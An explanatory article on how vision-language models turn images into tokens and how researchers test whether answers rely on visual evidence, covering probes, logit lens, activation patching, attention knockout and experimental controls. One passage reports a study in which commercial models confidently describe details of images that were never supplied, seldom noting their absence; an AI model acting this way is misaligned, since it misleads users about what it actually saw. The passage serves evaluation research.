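# How vision-language models represent, use, lose and recover visual evidence

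## How an image becomes part of a language model's input

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts, screens and street scenes. Most VLMs join a vision network to a large language model that developers first trained on text alone. Research on how these models work often uses three families with public weights: LLaVA, a research model first published in 2023; Qwen-VL, from Alibaba; and Llama-3.2-Vision, from Meta.

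A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a banana on a table and asked "What colour is the banana?" The answer "yellow" could come from the pixels or from the model's prior, which is the answer its training favours regardless of what the picture shows. Visual evidence is the information in the image that bears on the correct answer, here the colour inside the banana's outline. Visual grounding is the answer's dependence on that evidence. Repainting the banana blue in the photograph would change a grounded answer, but repainting the wall behind it would not.

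Some authors use "grounding" differently, to mean finding where an object is. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) separates the two senses. The distinction matters because a model can locate the banana and still answer from its prior. The paper scores models with a metric from *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023), which checks whether an answer relies on the objects the question is about. LXMERT, an early vision-language transformer, answered 70% of the questions in one ordinary test set correctly, but about 71% of those correct answers counted as badly grounded. That share may not hold for current models. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on where one object stood relative to another in photographs, and the model's accuracy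 fell from 85% to 26% when the image was withheld. This average drop doesn't show which individual answers relied on the image.

To explain how a VLM uses an image, we need to know what each stage of the model records about the image, how later stages transform that information, whether and where evidence is lost, and what restores it. Answering these questions requires knowing what the stages are and how they connect.

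### From pixels to image tokens

The model's software first resizes the photograph and cuts it into square patches, 14 by 14 pixels in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, then passes the vectors through a few dozen layers, where each vector takes in information from the others. The final vector for a patch on the banana therefore describes that patch in its surroundings. A vector from the tabletop may also contain information about the fruit, which complicates many experiments. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) swapped the features of single objects in photographs and cautioned that features inside an object's bounding box can hold information from outside it.

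The connector converts the encoder's vectors to the length and coordinate system that the language model uses. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, the connector is a single trainable matrix that maps each vector into the space of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the language model's input. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. Both connectors produce image tokens, which are positions in the language model's sequence that each hold a vector derived from part of the image. This vector has the same length as a word embedding but corresponds to no entry in the vocabulary. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives this as one reason VLMs are harder to interpret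 than text-only models, since hundreds of input positions have no predefined meaning.

The number of image tokens depends on the model. A photograph of 336 by 336 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. LLaVA-1.5 turns each patch into one image token, so it has 576 tokens (*Moving Beyond Diversity*, 2026). Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of two by two patches into one token, so the same photograph becomes a 12 by 12 grid of 144 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens for this model as height times width divided by 14 × 14 × 4. In Qwen3-VL, patches are 16 pixels wide and each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 12 by 12 grid requires an image of 384 by 384 pixels.

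In Qwen2.5-VL, a banana whose bounding box measures 112 by 56 pixels occupies eight of the image's 144 tokens if the box lines up with the grid, and up to fifteen if it does not. Larger images give more tokens. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and compressed the result into a fixed number of tokens, whereas its successors let the number vary with the size of the input.

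### From image tokens to an answer

The language backbone receives one long sequence of tokens. Usually the image tokens come first, followed by the question's tokens (perhaps half a dozen for "What colour is the banana?") and a few formatting tokens. The last token typically marks the start of the model's turn, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position.

Every position has a running vector, the residual stream. The backbone is a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B), and each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer performs two additions on the vector x at each position:

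x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. *Counting Circuits* (2026) writes the operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and M is the causal mask, which sets the weight of every later position to zero. If a head's query at the word "banana" matches the keys of the eight tokens on the fruit, the head adds a mixture of their values, which may include the colour, to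 the residual stream at that word.

The backbone's MLP layers, which are separate from the connector's MLP, act on one position at a time. An MLP layer can turn colour information already at that position into support for a particular word, but it cannot use information from another position. In a LLaVA-style model, evidence on an image token can therefore affect the answer only through attention, so researchers can test a suspected route by blocking attention between chosen tokens.

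Because of the causal mask, image tokens that precede the question cannot attend to it. Their vectors at every layer are therefore the same whether the question is "What colour is the banana?" or "How many chairs are there?" The model has to select what is relevant to the question at the text positions.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. This produces scores (logits), which a softmax turns into probabilities, and ideally "yellow" gets the highest one. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) points out that in LLaVA the final vector is the sum of what each layer added at that position. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each layer or head contributed to "yellow" as against "blue", though the final rescaling makes these estimates approximate. After choosing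 a word, the model appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

### Three designs, and why findings may not carry over

LLaVA has the simplest of the three designs. The image enters only at the language model's input, and its tokens then pass through the same layers as the text tokens.

Qwen3-VL starts the same way but also adds image features inside the backbone. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own connector and adds the results to the residual stream at the image positions in the first three backbone layers. The team adapted this method from an earlier model called DeepStack. Image features therefore enter at four points, without lengthening the sequence. If an experimenter corrupts the image tokens only at the input, three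 uncorrupted sets of features still enter in those layers.

Llama-3.2-Vision feeds the image to the language model through cross-attention layers instead of placing it in the text sequence. In the 11-billion-parameter version, eight of the 40 layers are cross-attention layers. In these layers, the queries come from the text positions, the keys and values come from the vision encoder's output, and the model adds the result to the text's residual stream. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) traces this design to earlier models such as Flamingo. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the model divides a 560-by-560-pixel image into a 40-by-40 grid of patches and, for each patch, joins the outputs of six encoder layers end to end. Meta froze the language model's weights while training the encoder and the cross-attention layers on images,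 whereas the Qwen Team trained all parts together after a first stage that changed only the connector.

Llama-3.2-Vision has no image tokens in its backbone. In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) count between 1,601 and 6,404 visual vectors per image, which serve only as keys and values and are never updated by the backbone. Findings about how image tokens change from layer to layer inside LLaVA therefore don't apply to this model, and neither do methods that edit those tokens. Lee and colleagues also found that the cross-attention layers give the most weight to the same visual features from one layer to the next. When they discarded about half of the features after the first such layer, accuracy on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, fell only from 72.6% to 72.1%.

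Two models that add image features at both the input and deeper layers can differ in which features determine their answers. Du and colleagues gave the input and the deeper layers different versions of one photograph, with a single object recoloured from red to blue in one version, and asked for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B, recolouring the object only at the input changed 81 of 124 answers to blue, while recolouring it only at the deeper layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the deeper layers changed 80 of 128 answers, and recolouring at the input changed six. DeepStack's deeper layers receive a sharper view of the image, which may explain the reversal, but the two models also differ in training and many other ways, and Du and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The features added at Qwen3-VL's deeper layers can still affect its answers. In a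 test with striped shapes, conflicting features at those layers switched 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred, although the blur alone caused no errors.

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) argue that the layer most important for reading text in an image depends on the model's architecture. They removed, one layer at a time, the directions in the residual stream that separate a photograph containing writing from the same photograph with the writing painted out. Reading suffered most when they did this around the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B, and in the early layers of Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which take in the image only once. Their own results seem to weaken this claim, because the layer where removal did the most damage varied about as much between datasets as between architectures. In Qwen3-VL-4B it was layer 18 for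 everyday scenes, 30 for a mixed reading benchmark and 4 for infographics, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B was most sensitive near its last layers on all three.

Some findings hold across different ways of bringing the image into the model. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) needed a different interface for each of these designs, yet found a broadly similar division of labour among components in five VLMs, including Llama-3.2-Vision. However, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* warns that results from probes (classifiers trained on internal vectors) often depend on the architecture. It is therefore sensible to treat a result as applying only to the models tested until someone repeats it on another design.

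### Where the evidence can disappear

If the banana in the photograph really is blue and the model answers "yellow", the failure could have occurred at any of five points.

The vision encoder may not have recorded the colour in a usable form, for instance because the fruit is tiny or in shadow. If so, no later part of the model can recover it from the image.

The connector may lose visual evidence if it merges or pools vectors, because this compresses them, and some kinds of evidence survive compression better than others. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that Idefics2 kept its performance with as few as 64 image tokens on most tasks, except those that involve a lot of reading. The paper also holds that a plain linear connector retains all the encoded information because it does no pooling. That may be true mathematically, but the backbone can't necessarily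 use all the information a vector retains.

Visual information can also be lost in the transfer to text. The image tokens may still encode an object's colour while attention fails to carry it to the question's tokens or to the last token. Salazar and colleagues found that an object's identity passes directly from the image tokens to the last token, while spatial relations pass through the question's tokens first. A failure on one route therefore need not affect the other.

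Visual evidence may also reach the last token but be outweighed by the model's prior. When the model is shown a blue banana, for example, the image raises the logit for "blue" while the prior raises the logit for "yellow", and the model answers with whichever is larger. An experiment with blue bananas, described later, distinguishes this case from a failure to record the colour.

Fifth, when a model generates a long output, such as a description of several paragraphs, its own earlier words fill more and more of the sequence. The model can then attend less to the image, and a mistaken word early on becomes input for everything after it.

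These five failures can produce the same wrong word but need different repairs. Strengthening attention to the banana's image tokens might help when the transfer is weak, but it would not help if the encoder missed the colour.

To tell them apart, researchers need access to the model's weights, because they have to record its internal vectors and often alter them during a run. Activation patching, for example, copies a vector from one run into another. Outsiders can send images to a closed commercial model and study its answers, but they cannot read its internal vectors, and its developer may not disclose even basic facts about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) said that little was publicly known about the size of GPT-4 or Claude 3. The evidence on internal mechanisms therefore comes almost entirely from open-weight models, and mostly from small ones. The largest Qwen3-VL model that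 Du and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, although the family extends to 235 billion.

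## Preparing a test of whether and where the image matters

The simplest way to find out whether a VLM needs images to answer a set of questions is to ask the same questions without them. If accuracy hardly falls, the questions are a poor basis for studying visual evidence, because the model can answer most of them without seeing the images.

### The run without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four commercial models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They removed the images or video frames from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. Their "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Each model's average score across the benchmarks was between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the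 medical ones near the top.

The models seldom pointed out that the image was missing. In a separate test of 200 questions about nonexistent pictures, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and guessing would get about half of them right. A model with 75% accuracy when shown the scans would get a mirage score of 67% even if it only guessed without them. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts they give for a later filtering step don't fit this claim. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions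 (32%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images, and adding the images raised its accuracy by 37 points.

They also trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every commercial VLM they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. The result doesn't show that the other models exploit the same patterns, because the small model was trained on over 570,000 questions from the same benchmark.

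How the experimenter withholds the image also affects the result. When the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. In MMMU-Pro, a test of 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five. The team infers that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were there, but the instruction to guess may simply make it less thorough. Either way, a control that announces the missing image can underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

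One remedy is to discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and kept only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Part of that loss is again due to luck, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of the questions. The filter also skews the set of questions that remains. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing, possibly because the wording of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

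How much the image helps varies greatly with the subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the image added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy in one of ten domains and 77.3 in another. The paper attributes models' failure to use images to the training objective. When a question almost determines its answer, a model that ignores every image can still reach nearly the lowest possible training loss, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish it from one that uses them.

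Researchers who want to study a model's internals can avoid much of this by drawing the images themselves. Salazar and colleagues placed coloured shapes at the top, bottom, left or right of a plain picture and made 400 examples for each of three tasks: naming an object, saying where it is, and saying where it is relative to another. Qwen3-VL-4B answered every example correctly with the image, and got 24.5%, 24% and 25% without it. Guessing would give 25% on the two position tasks, which have four possible answers. On photographs, removing the image reduced the model's accuracy at naming objects from 97.9% to 9.6%.

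Even a drop this large doesn't show whether the model used the image for a particular answer. A model that answers "yellow" both with and without the photograph of the banana may still have read the colour from the photograph when it was present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the two responses for each question, but therefore treats the comparison only as a behavioural proxy for whether the model used the image. Testing the model with a second image that calls for a different answer is more informative.

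### Choosing the second image

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in one controlled respect and have different correct answers, such as images of a yellow banana and the same banana painted blue, each with the question "What colour is the banana?" Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying vectors between two runs reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the inputs. Repainting the banana can therefore reveal where the model handles its colour, but not which components recognise the question as one about colour, because those do the same thing in both runs.

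Researchers have built the second input in several ways:

| Second input | What it preserves | What else may change | Does it have a different correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic counterfactual | Everything except the chosen property | Little, if the drawing is exact | Yes |
| Another photograph with one label changed | The question and the other labels | Background, lighting, viewpoint | Yes |
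| Mirrored photograph | Objects, colours, sizes | Position of every object, direction of any writing | For left-right questions |
| Edited photograph | Most of the scene outside the edit | Traces left by the editing tool | Yes |
| Blank image | The question and, at equal size, the number of image tokens | All content disappears | No |
| Gaussian noise on image tokens | The question and the number of image tokens | Vectors may become unlike any that a real image produces | No |

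Mirroring is easy and keeps the scene natural, and Salazar and colleagues used it for left-right questions about photographs. After mirroring, however, the token that covered the banana may cover a patch of wall, so researchers can swap all the image tokens at once but can't swap the banana's tokens in place.

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) instead matched photographs by their labels. For example, they might pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. The grass, light and camera angle differ between the two photographs, and the paper relies on earlier evidence that vision encoders recognise objects despite such changes. That evidence may be enough for asking which animal is in the picture, but it is weaker support for tracing a subtle property that the background might also affect.

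Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edited only the part of the photograph that the question is about, to try to keep the background unchanged. They began with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the object red?" and had GPT-4o propose a replacement, such as green. A segmentation model then outlined the object, and an image editor repainted the region inside the outline. The team inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or spilled outside the region. They kept a pair of images only if the model answered correctly on the original and changed its answer on the edited version.

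In tests with these pairs on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, an older VLM, information about objects mattered mainly in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations mainly in layers 9 to 15. These ranges come from yes-or-no questions and from pairs in which the edit changed the model's answer, so they may not hold for open questions or for edits that fail to change it.

A blank image removes all the visual evidence without suggesting a competing answer. This helps test whether the question tokens' representations from a normal run carry enough visual information to restore the answer. But a plain white image is an unusual match for a question about a banana, and the model may respond to that mismatch.

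Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, can disrupt the model further. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word substitution in GPT-2 small, a text-only model. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally copy the right name, and on intact sentences they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. After one name was swapped for another, these heads attended to the new answer. Under noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a set of earlier heads that guide these heads repaired the answer fully after a word swap, but only about half of it under noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the model's processing as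 well as removing the information.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that every result obtained with noise is false, but they recommend noise only where no suitable substitution exists. Liu and colleagues used noise because it works on all five VLMs they studied, which take in images in different ways. They added noise with three times the standard deviation of the clean visual tokens, which was enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

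#### An early result that depended on noise

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing from text-only models to BLIP. This VLM has an image encoder, a question encoder that receives image information through cross-attention, and a decoder that generates the answer. The team corrupted all 577 vectors that represent the image with noise, then restored one internal vector at a time from an undamaged run. Across 200 questions about colour, restoring a vector had much effect only in the question encoder's final layer and the decoder's last three layers.

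The team thought BLIP might process image and text separately until the end, or that its final layers might override weaker contributions from earlier ones. When Golovanevsky and colleagues repeated the experiment on BLIP, again only the last MLP layer mattered with noise, but the middle layers mattered with matched photographs. Photographs altered by an image generator gave much the same pattern as the matched photographs. The agreement between these two kinds of natural-looking pair is good evidence for a third explanation, that the noise strongly influenced the early result.

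### Reading what a vector records

Once the inputs are ready, researchers can record the model's internal vectors and look for the visual evidence in them. A linear probe does this with labelled examples. To test for the banana's colour, a researcher would:

1. run the model on many photographs of blue and yellow bananas and save the vector h at one chosen layer and position;
2. train a simple classifier on some of the saved vectors, leaving the model's own weights unchanged;
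3. measure the classifier's accuracy on photographs that it did not see in training.

The classifier computes

p(colour | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where training sets the matrix W and the vector b. If it does well on new photographs, the vector contains information from which a linear rule can predict colour. That information might still not be colour itself. If all the blue bananas came from studio photographs, the probe could succeed by recognising a studio.

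The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector hₗ after layer l, applies the model's final rescaling step and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U:

zₗ = U · norm(hₗ)

The entries of zₗ are logits. Applying the lens to the last token after each layer shows where "blue" overtakes "yellow". Liu and colleagues also subtract each layer's result from the next layer's to estimate how much a layer moves the prediction towards the correct answer. Wang and colleagues applied the lens separately to the outputs of attention and MLP layers in LLaVA. In their examples, attention layers favoured words related to the evidence, such as "ski", and MLP layers favoured "yes" or "no".

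The unembedding matrix is trained only on vectors from the last layer. An early layer may encode blue in a form that the matrix doesn't map to the word "blue", so the logit lens can miss evidence that a probe trained on that layer might find.

Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher has read out. A probe might recover the colour of the wall from the last token even though changing that colour in the image never changes the answer. Palit and colleagues make this objection to earlier VLM studies that relied on probes. Bereska and Gavves (2024) make the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, where they class probes among methods for finding concepts and reserve "mechanistic" for work that seeks the causal steps from input to output. To show that the model uses a recorded property, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether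 the answer changes.

### Changing the computation

Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from reading other chosen tokens. It extends the causal mask M, which already hides later positions. For every pair of positions on the chosen route, where i would read from j, the experimenter sets

Mᵢⱼ = −∞

in one layer or in all of them. The corresponding weights become zero. The experimenter then compares accuracy with and without the block.

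Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking some of them increases the others. If 0.3 of the last token's attention were on the image, blocking the image would multiply its remaining weights by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A knockout therefore removes visual evidence and also amplifies the token's attention to everything else. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model can do without the blocked route, but it may still use that route in a normal run. Knockout and activation patching sometimes give different results for this reason, as the later discussion of tracing routes to the answer will show.

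Activation patching leaves the routes open and changes what travels along them. With the two bananas, it takes three runs:

1. The model answers the question about the original, yellow banana, and the experimenter records the output.
2. The model answers the same question about the blue banana, and the experimenter saves its internal vectors as well as the output.
3. The model answers about the yellow banana again, but at layer l the experimenter overwrites the vectors at a chosen set of positions S with the saved ones. The later layers then run as usual.

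In symbols, the vector at position k in the third run is

h′ₗ(k) = h̃ₗ(k) if k is in S, and hₗ(k) otherwise

where h comes from the yellow run and h̃ from the blue one. If the answer moves from "yellow" to "blue", the copied vectors carried information that can change the answer. The experimenter repeats the third run for other layers and positions. Both images need to produce the same number of tokens in the same arrangement, so for a model like Qwen3-VL they should have the same size.

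S can contain all the image tokens, the question's tokens or only the last token. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces like these, then moving to the outputs of single layers and attention heads. Path patching is finer still, because it lets a patched component affect only one later component. This shows whether the first affects the second directly.

A patched vector contains the results of all the layers before it. Copying the last token's vector after the final layer always reproduces the counterfactual answer, because only the output remains to be computed. We therefore can't tell from this result where the colour came from. Patching the last token at an earlier layer may fail, as it does in some colour conflicts described later.

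The direction of copying also matters, because copying from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the answer needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show why the results can differ. In the first, the model says "blue" only if head A locates the banana and head B reads its colour. Restoring either head alone does not restore the answer, but damaging either one breaks it. In the second, A and B both read the colour and either is enough, so restoring one repairs the answer and damaging only one does no harm.

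Real models can have spare parts of the second kind. Some heads in text-only models become active only after an experimenter disables another head, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. Disabling a component can therefore have little effect even when that component plays a large role in normal operation.

### Scoring the effect of a patch

Salazar and colleagues measure how far a patch moves the model towards the counterfactual answer:

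restoration score = (P patched − P original) / (P counterfactual − P original)

P is the probability of the counterfactual answer, here "blue", in each of the three runs. Suppose that the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.02 for the yellow banana and 0.92 for the blue one. After patching, the yellow-banana run gives it 0.65. The score is

(0.65 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70

so the patch produced 70% of the change that replacing the whole image would have produced. If the first two probabilities are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

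The score can also mislead when the model uses an unexpected word. In one experiment with shapes, the patched model ranked the correct position first among the four permitted answers in every case, yet the average score was 0.08 because much of the probability had gone to words outside the list, such as "center". Judging by the score alone, the position would have seemed to be missing, but reading the outputs revealed the problem.

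Zhang and Nanda point out another weakness of probabilities, which is that they can't fall below zero. In the banana example, "blue" starts at 0.02. A component that works against "blue" can lower it by no more than 0.02, and the experimenter may not notice so small a change. They prefer the difference between two logits, which has no such floor. Liu and colleagues use this measure in their noise experiments. With Δ as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one, they define

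indirect effect = Δ patched − Δ corrupted

total effect = Δ clean − Δ corrupted

and divide the first by the second to compare examples. The same calculation works for the bananas if "blue" takes the place of the correct answer, the blue-banana run counts as clean and the yellow-banana run as corrupted. If "blue" and "yellow" share all the probability, the three logit differences are −3.9 for the yellow banana, 2.4 for the blue one and 0.6 after patching. The ratio is 0.71, almost the same as the restoration score.

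The two measures disagree more about weak patches. A patch that raised the probability of "blue" only from 0.02 to 0.10 would have a restoration score of 0.09 but a logit ratio of 0.27. The logit ratio is more useful for finding every component that contributes, while the restoration score is better for predicting whether the answer will change. The logit difference is also unaffected by a component that raises the logits of all colour words equally. This is usually desirable, since such a component doesn't distinguish blue from yellow.

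A third measure, interchange intervention accuracy, counts answers instead of measuring shifts:

accuracy = (number of patched runs that give the predicted answer) / (number of patched runs)

The prediction comes from a hypothesis about what the copied vector represents. In the simplest case, the prediction is the counterfactual answer, and the example above would count as a success because "blue" reached 0.65. The measure is more useful when a patch should change one property and leave another alone. Suppose the original image shows a yellow banana, the second shows a blue cup, and the hypothesis is that a vector carries colour but not identity. Copying that vector should make the model describe a blue banana, which appears in neither image. An answer of "blue cup" would count against the hypothesis. However, the measure treats a success at 51% the same as one at 99%.

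### Controls

Salazar and colleagues keep only pairs that the model answers correctly in both normal runs. Otherwise a failed patch is hard to interpret, because the counterfactual run may never have contained the right evidence. This rule also limits the conclusions to cases where the model succeeds. If Qwen3-VL calls a blue banana yellow, the rule excludes pairs with that photograph, and the remaining pairs show how the model reads colour when it gets the colour right. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain errors, so they kept both correctly and incorrectly answered examples and compared them.

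Any interference might harm a model, so researchers also interfere with random components for comparison. Wang and colleagues ranked LLaVA's attention heads by how much each helped correct answers and then removed the top ten. Average accuracy on their questions fell from 84.7% to 82.3%. Removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. In InstructBLIP, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by almost five points, while removing random ones did not lower it. A stricter control draws the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, because heads in some layers may matter more regardless of their function.

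Experiments that add or remove a direction in the residual stream need random directions for comparison. An added random direction should have the same length as the tested one, since a large enough push in any direction can change an answer. Removing a random direction does almost nothing, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it holds on average only 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length. A fairer comparison is to remove a direction along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along the tested one. For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends copying unrelated vectors as a control, together with ablation, which deletes a component's output or replaces it with an average.

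Searching through many components will turn up some that seem important by chance. Testing all 72 attention and MLP parts of Qwen3-VL-8B at the usual 5% threshold would flag between three and four on average, even if none had any effect. Liu and colleagues corrected for this and also required a minimum effect size. They searched for components on 1,000 examples, chose the strength of their intervention on 100 others, and measured the result on a further 400.

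*V-SEAM* shows why it matters to test heads on examples that weren't used to find them. Wang and colleagues strengthened helpful heads and weakened harmful ones, which raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% on the questions they had used to find the heads. When they used only 10% of the questions to find the heads, the gain on the full set, which included that 10%, was smaller. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, the same changes added between 0.8 and 1.8 points. The two tests differ in difficulty and content, so fitting to the original questions may not account for the whole gap, but the POPE figures are the better guide to how the heads behave on other questions.

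Repeating the experiment on several models reduces the risk of mistaking a quirk of one model for a general result. Salazar and colleagues checked their main results on three model families and on Qwen3-VL at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the general advice on patching comes from Zhang and Nanda, who tested only text models with up to six billion parameters. The experiments on one VLM, BLIP, support their warning about noise, but it is less clear how much noise distorts results in newer designs.

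## Checking what the vision encoder and the connector keep

If a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, its language backbone may never have received the colour. Researchers can check this by training the same linear probe at several points before the backbone and comparing how accurately it predicts the colour at each one.

### One probe at every stage

A researcher saves the vectors at the banana's patches after each encoder layer, at the encoder's output and at the connector's output. The researcher then trains a new probe on each set of vectors, using the same photographs, labels and training settings so that the probes' accuracies can be compared. Ideally, the test photographs have backgrounds that don't occur in the training photographs.

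Suppose accuracy is 98% at the encoder's output and 80% at the connector's. The connector may have discarded the colour of some bananas, for instance by compressing four patches into one vector, or it may have kept the colour in a form that a linear rule can't read. As an example of the second case, imagine one entry of the encoder's vector is +1 for blue and −1 for yellow, and another is +1 for light from the left and −1 for light from the right. If the connector passes on the lighting entry and the product of the two, multiplying them recovers the colour. But the blue bananas now lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the yellow ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates the two colours.

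Only a nonlinear connector can do this. Suppose instead that the connector is a single matrix A plus a constant c, so that z = Ax + c, and that no two encoder vectors x give the same output z. If A⁺ is a matrix that undoes A, then

Wx + b = WA⁺(z − c) + b

so every linear probe on the encoder's output has an equivalent on the connector's output. A probe with limited training data may still do worse on z, because A can shrink the direction that carries colour until other variation hides it.

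A probe with a hidden layer helps distinguish the two explanations. If it gets back to 98%, the colour survived the connector. If it fails, the colour may be gone, but a larger probe or one trained on more photographs might still find it. A large enough network can read the colour from raw pixels, so the success of a very flexible probe is only weak evidence that the backbone can easily use the colour.

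The number of vectors can also change between stages, as it does in Qwen2.5-VL, so a fair comparison uses all the vectors from the same area of the image at both stages.

### Dot positions in scatter plots

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues compared probes in the encoder and the language model to explain why VLMs misread charts. They drew 768 scatter plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points at whole-number coordinates, and gave each point its own combination of shape and colour. Each of their 3,968 questions asked for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest value on an axis, or the average position.

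Llama-3.2-Vision 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. All three always gave the correct number of points when there was one, and never did when there were 16.

The team first used activation patching inside the encoder. They took two plots with different answers, copied the vectors for the patches containing dots from one run into the other, and counted how often the answer switched. At the encoder's input it always switched, as it had to, because copying the dots there amounts to swapping the images. In deeper layers, copying the dot patches switched the answer less often, and copying either the dot patches or the remaining patches alone was less effective than copying the whole layer. Some of the information about the dots had evidently spread to patches of blank background.

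Next, the team trained probes to read coordinates. Each layer had 16 probes, one for each combination of shape and colour, with 1,200 training images and 400 test images. The test images placed the target at pairs of coordinates that the probes had not seen in training. In all three encoders the probes were 100% accurate. (The encoder's output also contains position codes, which a later section traces.)

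Accuracy was lower inside the language models. In Llama it rose after the first cross-attention layer but never reached the encoder's level. In LLaVA-OneVision it dropped sharply and did not recover, while in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. The models' answers followed a similar pattern. When asked for the coordinates of every point, InternVL3 was nearly always right, but the other two models' accuracy fell to about 20% on crowded plots.

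Supplying the correct coordinates as text substantially improved Llama's and LLaVA-OneVision's answers, so misread coordinates had caused many of their errors. Llama's answers about distance did not improve, apparently because it made mistakes with squares and square roots. The correct coordinates made all three models' answers worse on plots with up to 128 points, where the questions were about correlations, clusters and other overall patterns.

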